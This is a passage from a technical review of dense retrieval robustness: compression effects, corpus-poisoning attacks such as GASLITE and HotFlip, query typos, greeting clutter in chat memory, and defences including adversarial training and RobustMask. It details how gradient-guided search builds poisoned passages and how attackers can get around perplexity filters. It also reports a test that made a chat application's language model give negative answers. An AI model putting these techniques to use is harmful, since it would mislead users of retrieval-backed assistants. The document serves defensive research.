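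Which dimensions are removed from an embedding matters more than how many. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, tested models that embed images and text in the same space. The models classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with descriptions of the possible labels, which resembles retrieval from a very small collection. The largest model, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, ranked the right label in its top five for 89.0% of the photographs. Removing 405 of its 1,024 embedding directions at random lowered this to 83.9%, while removing the 405 along which embeddings vary least lowered it only to 88.4%.

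Removing well-chosen directions can improve a retriever. Zuo and Khashabi (2026), in *More Than Efficiency*, discarded the 10% of directions along which a dataset's queries varied least. This raised nDCG@10 for 95 of 126 combinations of retriever and dataset. Choosing the directions from queries and documents together helped in only 71, and one retriever lost 53% of its score on a programming dataset.

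Removing 10% of the dimensions therefore did far more harm in that case than removing a random half did on average in Takeshita and colleagues' tests. The comparison is not exact, because Zuo and Khashabi's procedure also subtracts the average embedding from every vector, which can itself change the ranking. Still, the average effect of removing dimensions at random is a poor guide to the effect of removing a particular set of directions.

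### Storing embeddings in fewer bits

Operators of large indexes often save memory by quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. Embeddings usually use 32-bit numbers, and rounding these to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values for each. If the entries of a 768-dimensional vector lie between −0.15 and 0.15, the rounding error is typically 0.009 long and at most 0.016. Swapping the two documents in the earlier example takes an error of 0.03 even in the worst direction, so rounding the query could not swap them.

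The measured losses at 8 bits are correspondingly small. Seputis and colleagues found that nDCG@10 fell by at most 0.005 on their five collections. In *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which covers 33 dense retrievers and 551 tasks, the average loss was 1.95 points out of 100. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) reports that 8-bit embeddings performed at most 6.6% worse than 32-bit ones across several tasks and sizes, and that there was no difference in retrieval at 1,024 dimensions.

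Storing one bit per number, usually its sign, is much more damaging. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, the vector of signs is 37 degrees from the original. Even after the best rescaling, the error is 60% as long as the embedding. Losses in *HAKARI-Bench* averaged 6.5 points but varied between models. *Dimension vs. Precision* (2025) calls the effect of one-bit storage "catastrophic" for a small 384-dimension encoder on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, although 8-bit storage did almost no harm. A short embedding has fewer signs to compare, so random errors average out less.

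Much of the loss at one bit is recoverable. *HAKARI-Bench* also tested a two-stage search, which uses the compressed vectors to find 100 candidates and then ranks these with the original vectors. This reduced the average loss from 6.5 points to 0.93 at one bit, and from 1.95 to 0.09 at 8 bits. The relevant documents had mostly dropped a few places but stayed in the top 100. The two-stage search requires keeping the original vectors as well as the compressed ones.

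*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of the many-rivals effect. With 2 bits per number, the encoders lost 1% to 4% of their retrieval quality on 10,000 documents, but 10% to 23% on 2.68 million. A larger collection has many more documents that an error can lift above the right one, even though the errors in the vectors are no larger. With 3 bits, five of the six encoders lost only 1% to 3% of nDCG@10, and the loss stayed small as the collection grew for the three encoders that the paper highlights. A compression test on a small sample can therefore underestimate the loss on a full index, particularly at very low precision.

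The rounding method also matters. In the same paper, the encoder BGE-large at 3 bits kept 97% and 99% of its score on two collections when the method cut off extreme values before rounding, but only 77% and 73% when the largest value set the range. Three bits allow eight levels, so one extreme value can cause most of the other numbers to be rounded to the same two or three levels.

*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) found that combining fewer bits with fewer dimensions generally hurts retrieval more than classification, clustering or judging how similar two sentences are. When embeddings were compressed to 0.01% of their original storage, all five models lost more than half of their retrieval score.

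Average scores can also hide changes in which documents are retrieved. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) examined compression of the encoders rather than the stored vectors. At 4 bits, nDCG@10 barely changed, but 13% to 22% of the top ten documents were different, and the tenth document dropped out of the list for about half of all queries. Such turnover is expected when many documents have nearly equal scores.

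Almost all the documents that dropped out were ones the benchmarks count as irrelevant, so the score didn't reflect the change. This is reassuring for a person looking for one good answer, but less so for a system that passes all ten documents to a language model, because different irrelevant passages could change what the model writes. Benchmarks also often leave most documents unjudged, so some that count as irrelevant may have been useful.

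### Chosen perturbations of the same length

These experiments are good evidence that dense retrievers tolerate rounding, moderate compression and small random storage errors. Operators have little reason to worry about storing vectors in 8 bits, but they should test 2-bit vectors on a collection as large as the one they will deploy.

The same experiments provide very little evidence about deliberately chosen perturbations. Suppose the best document for a query scores 0.8, an unrelated one scores 0.5, and the cosine between the two documents is 0.5. The documents are then a distance of 1 apart, and a perturbation of length 0.3 along the line between them makes their scores equal. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is almost as long, at 0.28, but typically changes the difference between the scores by only 0.01. The 2% average loss that Morris and colleagues measured at this noise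 level therefore does not rule out that a chosen perturbation of about the same length could rank an unrelated document above the best one.

Few attackers can add a vector of their choice to an embedding. Someone who can edit the index does not need a subtle perturbation, since they could replace a stored vector with the embedding of an expected query. Most outsiders can only submit text. None of these retrieval tests perturbed the text, so they cannot show whether a typo, a paraphrase or a poisoned passage would move an embedding in a harmful direction.

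## Retrieval models when the text is changed

There are no intermediate points between one word and another, so an attacker searching for a harmful text cannot simply follow a gradient. But an encoder first looks up an input vector for each token, and the attacker can use the gradient of a document's score with respect to those vectors as a close substitute.

### Searching over words

Let g be the gradient of the score at one token's input vector. Replacing that token, a, with another token, b, moves the input from the vector e_a to the vector e_b. If the score is nearly linear over that distance, it changes by about

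g · (e_b − e_a).

Suppose g is (2, −1), the current token's vector is (0.1, 0.3) and a candidate's is (0.4, 0.2). The difference is (0.3, −0.1), so the predicted gain is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Ebrahimi and colleagues based a search called HotFlip on this formula, and most later gradient-based attacks on text follow the same loop:

1. Compute the gradient at every token of the current text.
2. Predict the effect of each possible substitution and shortlist the most promising ones.
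3. Run the encoder on the shortlisted texts, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token text allows about 600,000 single substitutions. Testing them all would take one encoder run per substitution in every round, while the formula needs one backward pass and some dot products that take little compute. The formula's predictions can be poor because the score is nearly linear only over short distances, and two token vectors may be far apart. Step 3 corrects for this, so the formula only has to put a good substitution on the shortlist.

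### One target for many queries

Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could use this kind of search for corpus poisoning. They inserted passages aimed at a broad mixture of queries, including some the attacker had never seen. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), Ben-Tov and Sharif developed a stronger search, GASLITE, and tested it on more retrievers and with more realistic attack goals. Each inserted passage starts with a fixed statement that the attacker wants people to see, and the search changes only the words after it.

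The attacker has a sample of the queries to target and wants a passage that scores highly for all of them. The average of the passage's dot products with the queries equals its dot product with the average query embedding, so the objective is to maximise

(average query embedding) · (passage embedding).

Averaging the query vectors reduces many queries to a single target vector. The attacker needs the encoder's weights to compute gradients but doesn't need to read the collection. To insert several passages, the attacker groups similar queries and aims one passage at each group's average.

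One passage can match many queries more closely when the queries are similar to each other. If the query embeddings have length one and an average cosine of c with each other, no passage can have an average cosine with them above about √c. This limit is 1 for a single query, 0.71 for a set of queries with c = 0.5, and 0.32 for a more diverse set with c = 0.1.

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine retrievers, mostly with about 110 million parameters, on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

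| The attacker knows | Passages inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | Ranked first for every query tested, on all nine retrievers |
| A sample of queries about one concept | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of unseen queries, on six of the nine |
| A sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries, on most retrievers |

An attack is easiest when the query is known. In this case, GASLITE's passages each began with an unrelated toxic statement, followed by optimised words. On the five retrievers that use cosine similarity, the passages' average cosine with the query was between 0.83 and 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. Without the optimised words, the statements never reached the top ten. Repeating the query in place of the optimised words put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever.

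The earlier attack from Zhong and colleagues sometimes did worse than repeating the query. A major reason is that its search optimised a list of tokens, but an attacker can only submit text, which the encoder often split into a different list. GASLITE discards candidates whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back.

The concept results matter most in practice, because someone spreading false claims about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that person, however they word the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight concepts, used half of the queries about each to build the passages, and tested on the other half. Ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection, were enough to reach the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine retrievers. On Contriever, a retriever common in earlier attack research, a single passage reached the top ten for every query.

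When the queries covered all subjects, a single passage never reached the top ten, as expected from the √c limit. The attacker's share of the collection is a poor measure of effort here, because a passage competes only with the documents that score well for the same query. Adding unrelated documents lowers that share without making the attack harder.

To measure how much an attacker loses by needing real text, Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the average query vectors directly, as if a text existed for each one. For the concept attacks, GASLITE's real passages achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors on every retriever. At least for this objective, an attacker can find text whose vectors are close enough to the target that the need for real text offers little protection.

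The passages also worked outside the collection they were built for. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten of their Harry Potter passages, unchanged, to the text of the seven novels in OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves passages and gives them to a language model. At least one appeared among the three retrieved passages for 13 of 20 questions about the character, and 7 of the 20 answers became negative about him. The test was small, but the attack succeeded even though the application had cut the text into new pieces. In another test, ten passages raised an invented phone brand's appearances in the top ten from none to 76% of unseen shopping queries.

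### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

The retrievers use different scoring rules. With the dot product, a longer passage embedding scores higher for every query with which it has a positive cosine. If a relevant passage's embedding has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, another passage's embedding of length 4 matches its score with a cosine of only 0.3. Cosine similarity removes this advantage because it ignores the length of the embedding.

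GASLITE produced such long embeddings without being explicitly designed to seek them. On Contriever, its single-query passages had an average score of 3.45, compared with 1.41 for passages that repeated the query. Retrievers that use the dot product were generally more vulnerable, but to different degrees, because some encoders produce much longer embeddings than others under attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not know why the encoders differ. They caution that Contriever is unrepresentative, so earlier studies that relied on it probably made the typical retriever look more vulnerable than it is.

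Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, the more vulnerable ones tended to have embeddings crowded into a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have a high cosine. (If vectors were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be within about 0.04 of zero.) For example, E5's embeddings are more crowded than MiniLM's, and E5 was consistently easier to attack.

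A simple model shows why crowding could help an attacker. Suppose every embedding has length one and consists of a shared part of length √c and a part of length √(1 − c) that varies from text to text. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about c. A passage that points exactly along the shared direction scores √c for every query. A genuine passage scores c + (1 − c)s, where s is the cosine between its varying part and the query's. It outranks the inserted passage only if

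s > √c / (1 + √c).

The value of s has to exceed 0.17 when c = 0.04 and 0.47 when c = 0.8, so at the larger c a relevant passage must match the query much more closely to keep its higher rank.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across a few models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether it is causal. Li and colleagues later found a similar correlation on MS MARCO. Across seven retrievers, the average cosine between random documents correlated at 0.91 with the success of poisoning, and at 0.91 to 0.97 with the losses from misspellings, swapped words and synonyms in queries.

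They then tried to reduce the crowding directly by training a small encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with a penalty on similar document embeddings. The penalty lowered the average cosine similarity on a financial question collection from 0.80 to 0.14. Retrieval quality stayed the same, but the encoder did not become consistently more robust to changes in the queries.

The simple model predicts this, because the shared part adds the same amount, c, to every genuine document's score. Removing it does not change their order, so a typo does as much damage as before. Poisoning, however, exploits the shared part. In the model, lowering c from 0.80 to 0.14 reduces the s that a genuine passage needs to outrank the inserted one from 0.47 to 0.27. Li and colleagues report the effect of their training only for changes to queries, so it could still help against poisoning.

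### Defences that the attacker knows about

The optimised words in GASLITE's passages usually make no sense, so the text has high perplexity, meaning that its words are very hard for a language model to predict. On dot-product retrievers, the passages' embedding vectors are also unusually long. An operator can filter on either property, with a threshold that removes no genuine passages.

Both filters worked well against the original attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif then repeated the attack with an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a penalty to the objective for triggering it. Similar adaptive tests exposed weaknesses in many image defences. Against the perplexity filter on E5, the adapted passages kept most of their success, as did simpler versions that restricted the length or the choice of words.

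The length filter worked much better. On a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the adapted passages that passed the filter reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries, whereas a single passage had done so for every query without the filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a bypass, since earlier attacks achieved almost nothing against the same filter, and they expect that further work could improve it. Even so, one simple check greatly reduced the attack's success. This makes sense because the length filter removes the property that made the attack so effective, while a perplexity filter removes only a side effect of the search.

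### Typos, synonyms and poisoning on the same models

Studies usually test either attacks or ordinary errors, so it is hard to tell whether a model that resists one also resists the other. Li and colleagues tested eight retrievers on both. Two of them, Contriever and BGE-M3, are older-style encoders. The other six are built on large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three of these (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) are specialised for queries that require reasoning.

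They changed each query in one of five ways and measured how much nDCG@10 fell. The table shows four of these on MS MARCO, where queries average only six words:

| Change to the query | Loss of nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| One misspelt word | 6% to 12% for the three general LLM-based retrievers, about 17% for BGE-M3, 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, 42% for Contriever |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 22% to 27% |
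| Whole query paraphrased | 13% to 20% |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 3% to 10% |

The general LLM-based retrievers (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) are much better at handling typos, possibly because their training data contained so many. But they have little advantage with synonyms and paraphrases. The fifth change, swapping two words, lowered the performance of Contriever, an older encoder, by only about 3% on Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia. Several of the LLM-based retrievers lost more.

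Some of the loss from synonyms is probably due to poor synonyms. Li and colleagues generated them automatically, and one of their examples changes "come out" to "arriving out" in a question about a phone's release. A person might struggle with that query too. One bad word also does more damage in a short query than in a long one. On HotpotQA, where queries average almost 18 words, the loss from paraphrasing was only about 3%. A test that changes one word per query is therefore much harsher for some collections than for others, just as noise of a fixed length is harsher for inputs close to a decision boundary.

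For poisoning, Li and colleagues used a HotFlip-style search with full access to each model. They built passages from training queries on all subjects and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 for unseen queries. These are the percentages with 50 inserted passages, in collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million documents:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
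| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

The LLM-based retrievers were harder to poison overall than the older encoders, but the comparison includes only two older encoders, and Contriever's results are largely due to its dot-product scoring. The advantage over BGE-M3 alone is smaller, and DIVER and ReasonEmbed did worse than BGE-M3 on MS MARCO. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were harder to poison in most tests. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded for 25.1% of queries with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

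A retriever that resisted one kind of change could still be vulnerable to the other. GTE blocked every poisoned passage, but it was among the retrievers that lost more than a fifth of their score on MS MARCO when one word was replaced with a synonym.

GTE's zeros also need careful interpretation, because they show only that the search failed to find a successful attack. Li and colleagues used a weaker search than GASLITE, which had at least 1.4 times the success of a search similar to theirs in every concept attack. Using GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was about as vulnerable to concept attacks as the average older encoder, and that single-query attacks always put a passage in its top ten. Stella, an LLM-based encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, was only slightly more robust. The two studies used different model sizes and target queries, so their results don't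 directly contradict each other. But some of the apparent robustness of LLM-based retrievers may come from using a search that works poorly on large models, much as gradient masking made weak image defences look strong.

Inserting ideal vectors, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did, would help settle the question for GTE. If the average query embeddings themselves failed to reach the top 20, the protection would come from how GTE arranges its embeddings. If they succeeded, the obstacle would be finding text whose embedding is close to them, and a better search might overcome it.

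### Attacking a model without its weights

Li and colleagues also inserted the passages built for each retriever into the collections of all the others. Every success rate was below 1%, even with Contriever as the target. A passage that lies close to many queries in one model's space apparently does not do so in another's.

This is good news for operators whose encoder is secret, but it covers only the simplest attack without access to the encoder. A more capable attacker could train a copy that imitates the target's rankings and build passages against the copy. Li and colleagues did not test this attack, partly because a poor copy would make the target look safer than it is. Many operators also use public encoders, whose weights an attacker can download. MiniLM, the default in OpenWebUI, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif.

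### What a failed spectral-norm test means

Li and colleagues tested a version of the idea that a retriever is more robust when its Jacobian has a smaller spectral norm, which measures the network's greatest rate of change. Across seven retrievers, they found no significant correlation with any of their robustness measures. For misspelling, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.47 on the three datasets. For poisoning, they were 0.39 on MS MARCO and practically zero on the other two.

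This result is weak evidence against direction-based measures, because Li and colleagues computed the spectral norm of each large weight matrix and averaged these over the layers, rather than measuring the encoder's Jacobian. More precise estimates were impractical for models of this size. The average can change even when the network computes the same function. Suppose two successive layers each have a spectral norm of 1, with a ReLU between them. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 leaves every output the same, but raises the average from 1 to 5.05. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which can cancel the effect of the size of the preceding weights.

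The sample is also small. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Even an exact Jacobian would be of limited use for text, because it describes the effect of small changes in every direction, while text can be changed only by replacing one token's vector with another's, and that change may be large. Also, as with a classifier, the relevant slope is that of the gap between two scores, not of the whole output.

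A more relevant measure would use the gradient of the score gap to predict the effect of each permitted substitution. HotFlip and GASLITE already use almost the same quantity to build their shortlists. Their success suggests that directions remain informative for text, as long as one measures them for the right output and checks the predictions by running the encoder. Averaging over the weights to get a single number for the whole network loses nearly all of that information.

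### Greetings that outrank the answer

Some harmful texts come from ordinary use rather than from random generation or a search. In *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store past conversations and retrieve them later. These stores contain many uninformative fragments, such as greetings, apologies, error logs and system messages. They added such fragments to LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory for chat assistants, without tailoring them to any query.

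With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, NDCG@5 fell from 0.362 to 0.223, a loss of 38%, when greetings made up 5% of the collection. The highest-ranked greeting had an average rank of 1.6, so a phrase like "How can I assist you today?" was often the top result. All ten other types of fragment also lowered the score, with error logs lowering it the least, to 0.300. Performance dropped substantially even when noise made up only 1% of the collection.

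The failure depended on whether the query came with an instruction. Qwen3-Embedding can take a short description of the task before the query, and the 0.223 was measured without one. With an instruction, the greetings fell far down the list and the score largely recovered. Li and colleagues used the developers' instructions throughout, which may be one reason Qwen3 did so well in their tests. An operator who relied on those tests but left out the instruction could get very different results.

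Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is Qwen3's training data. A language model generated much of it, and it may be full of polite, assistant-like phrases. They could not check this because the details of the data are not public. Contriever and E5 are both very vulnerable to GASLITE but were largely unaffected by the greetings, so robustness to attacks does not predict robustness to this kind of clutter.

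The greetings may accidentally resemble GASLITE's target. A short, vague query has little to distinguish it from other vague queries, so its embedding may lie close to the average of many queries, and a generic phrase may lie in the same region. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, similar phrases have similar scores, so if one greeting outranks the right memory, others are likely to outrank it too and fill the remaining places.

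Chen and colleagues found this problem by testing with the kind of text that a deployed system stores. The standard benchmarks with clean queries did not reveal it, and neither of the usual tests would have. Gaussian noise on the embeddings would not have moved a greeting to the top, and an optimised attack would have shown only that some strange string can reach the top.

### Adversarial training

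Adversarial training, which held up better than most defences for image classifiers, also works for retrievers, but it has a drawback. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) examined how that drawback changes with model size and the amount of training data. They trained small encoders, with 0.5 to 87 million parameters, on 30,000 to 480,000 examples. The attack replaced important words in low-ranked documents with synonyms to raise the documents' ranking.

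After ordinary training, robustness to this attack improved only erratically as models and datasets grew. After adversarial training it was better at every size, and the improvement followed a smooth curve of the form

loss = (M / model size)^μ + δ,

where M, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results. The same form described the effect of more data. The loss measures how poorly the retriever distinguishes the relevant passage from wrong ones, in this case attacked documents.

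The constant δ is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became. In the fit for model size, δ is 0.22 and the loss of an 82-million-parameter model is about 0.224, so a larger model would barely lower the loss. In the fit for data, δ is 0.07 and the loss at 480,000 examples is about 0.086, which leaves more room for improvement. The two fits should nearly agree for the largest model with the most data, but they give 0.224 and 0.086, so neither is reliable enough for precise forecasts.

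Of the training methods that Liu and colleagues compared, adversarial training gave the best robustness but did poorly on ordinary queries. They estimate that improving both by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever would take a model with 175 billion parameters and ten times as much data. This is a very long extrapolation, because the larger model would be about 2,000 times the size of any they tested. The estimate is better treated as a sign that scaling alone would require a lot of compute and data.

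A cheaper method balances the two goals during training by adjusting the weight on adversarial examples at each step according to the current losses on attacked and ordinary data. Within a fixed budget of $5,000, this made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as standard training. The robustness score in that comparison also includes performance on unfamiliar subjects, so the gain doesn't measure resistance to attacks alone. None of these experiments tested inserted passages, in which the attacker can choose every word.

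### Certified ranking by random masking

Randomised smoothing can be adapted to text by averaging the scores of many copies of the text, each with random words hidden, instead of adding Gaussian noise. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to re-ranking, where a slower and more accurate model reorders the candidates that a first search found.

Suppose an attacker changes 3 words of a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO. If each copy hides 52 random words and shows 6, all three changed words are hidden in about 72% of the copies. Those copies are identical to copies of the original passage, so the attack can affect only the other 28%. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the attack can raise the passage's average score by at most 0.28. No choice of three new words can therefore move the passage into the top ten if its average score is more than 0.28 below that of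 the tenth-placed passage.

Hiding fewer words weakens the guarantee quickly. With only 17 of the 58 words hidden, at least one changed word is visible in 98% of the copies. But hiding more words leaves the model less text to score, so the scores of competing passages may move closer together. As the masking rate rose on MS MARCO, a smaller share of queries had any certificate, but the certificates covered more word changes.

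For one query and one list of candidates, the certificate guarantees that no document ranked below place K can enter the top K after an attacker replaces up to R of its words. The replacements can be any words, whereas an earlier method, CertDR, assumes that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also report that it certified more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text.

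The proof behind these figures limits how far a score can rise, but the published limit is too small because it includes an extra factor of one divided by the number of possible masks. In a four-word document with one word visible in each copy, changing one word affects a quarter of the copies. If the score of those copies goes from 0 to 1, the average rises by 0.25, but the published formula allows a rise of at most 0.0625. For passages of normal length, the factor is so small that almost any lead would count as certified. The results don't show this, so the experiments may have used a different formula.

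The other problem is that the limit also depends on the average score of the attacked copies, which RobustMask estimates by sampling. A guarantee has to cover the worst wording an attacker might choose, and the samples cannot include every wording, so Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies here too. Setting the average to its maximum of 1 gives a valid limit, as in the 58-word example, but would certify fewer documents. Until someone recalculates the certified percentages, they are best treated as unproven.

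The measured resistance to attacks does not depend on the proof. The table shows how often four earlier attacks moved a document into the top ten of a BERT-based ranker on TREC DL 2019, a set of carefully judged web queries. The attacks changed no more than 5% of each document. (The original caption calls these percentages defence success, but the accompanying discussion treats them as attack success.)

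| Attack | No defence | 30% of words masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the query | 92.9 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| Semantic collision | 51.2 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 9.8 |
| Pairwise anchor trigger | 29.3 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Word substitution (PRADA) | 78.6 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |

Masking clearly helps, and at moderate rates it reduces accuracy only slightly. MRR@10 measures how near the top the first relevant passage appears. On MS MARCO, it was 34.1 with 60% of the words masked, compared with 34.3 for the undefended ranker and 31.9 for CertDR. However, the ranker has to score many masked copies of each candidate, and Liu and colleagues tried between 50 and 200. All four attacks also predate the defence. An attacker who knew about the masking could spread words that raise its score throughout the document so that some always remain visible, or optimise the average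 score over many masks.

Even a corrected certificate would not cover corpus poisoning, in which an attacker inserts new passages. The certificate limits how far a document can rise in the ranking when someone replaces a few of its words, but an inserted passage has no original version or earlier rank to compare against.
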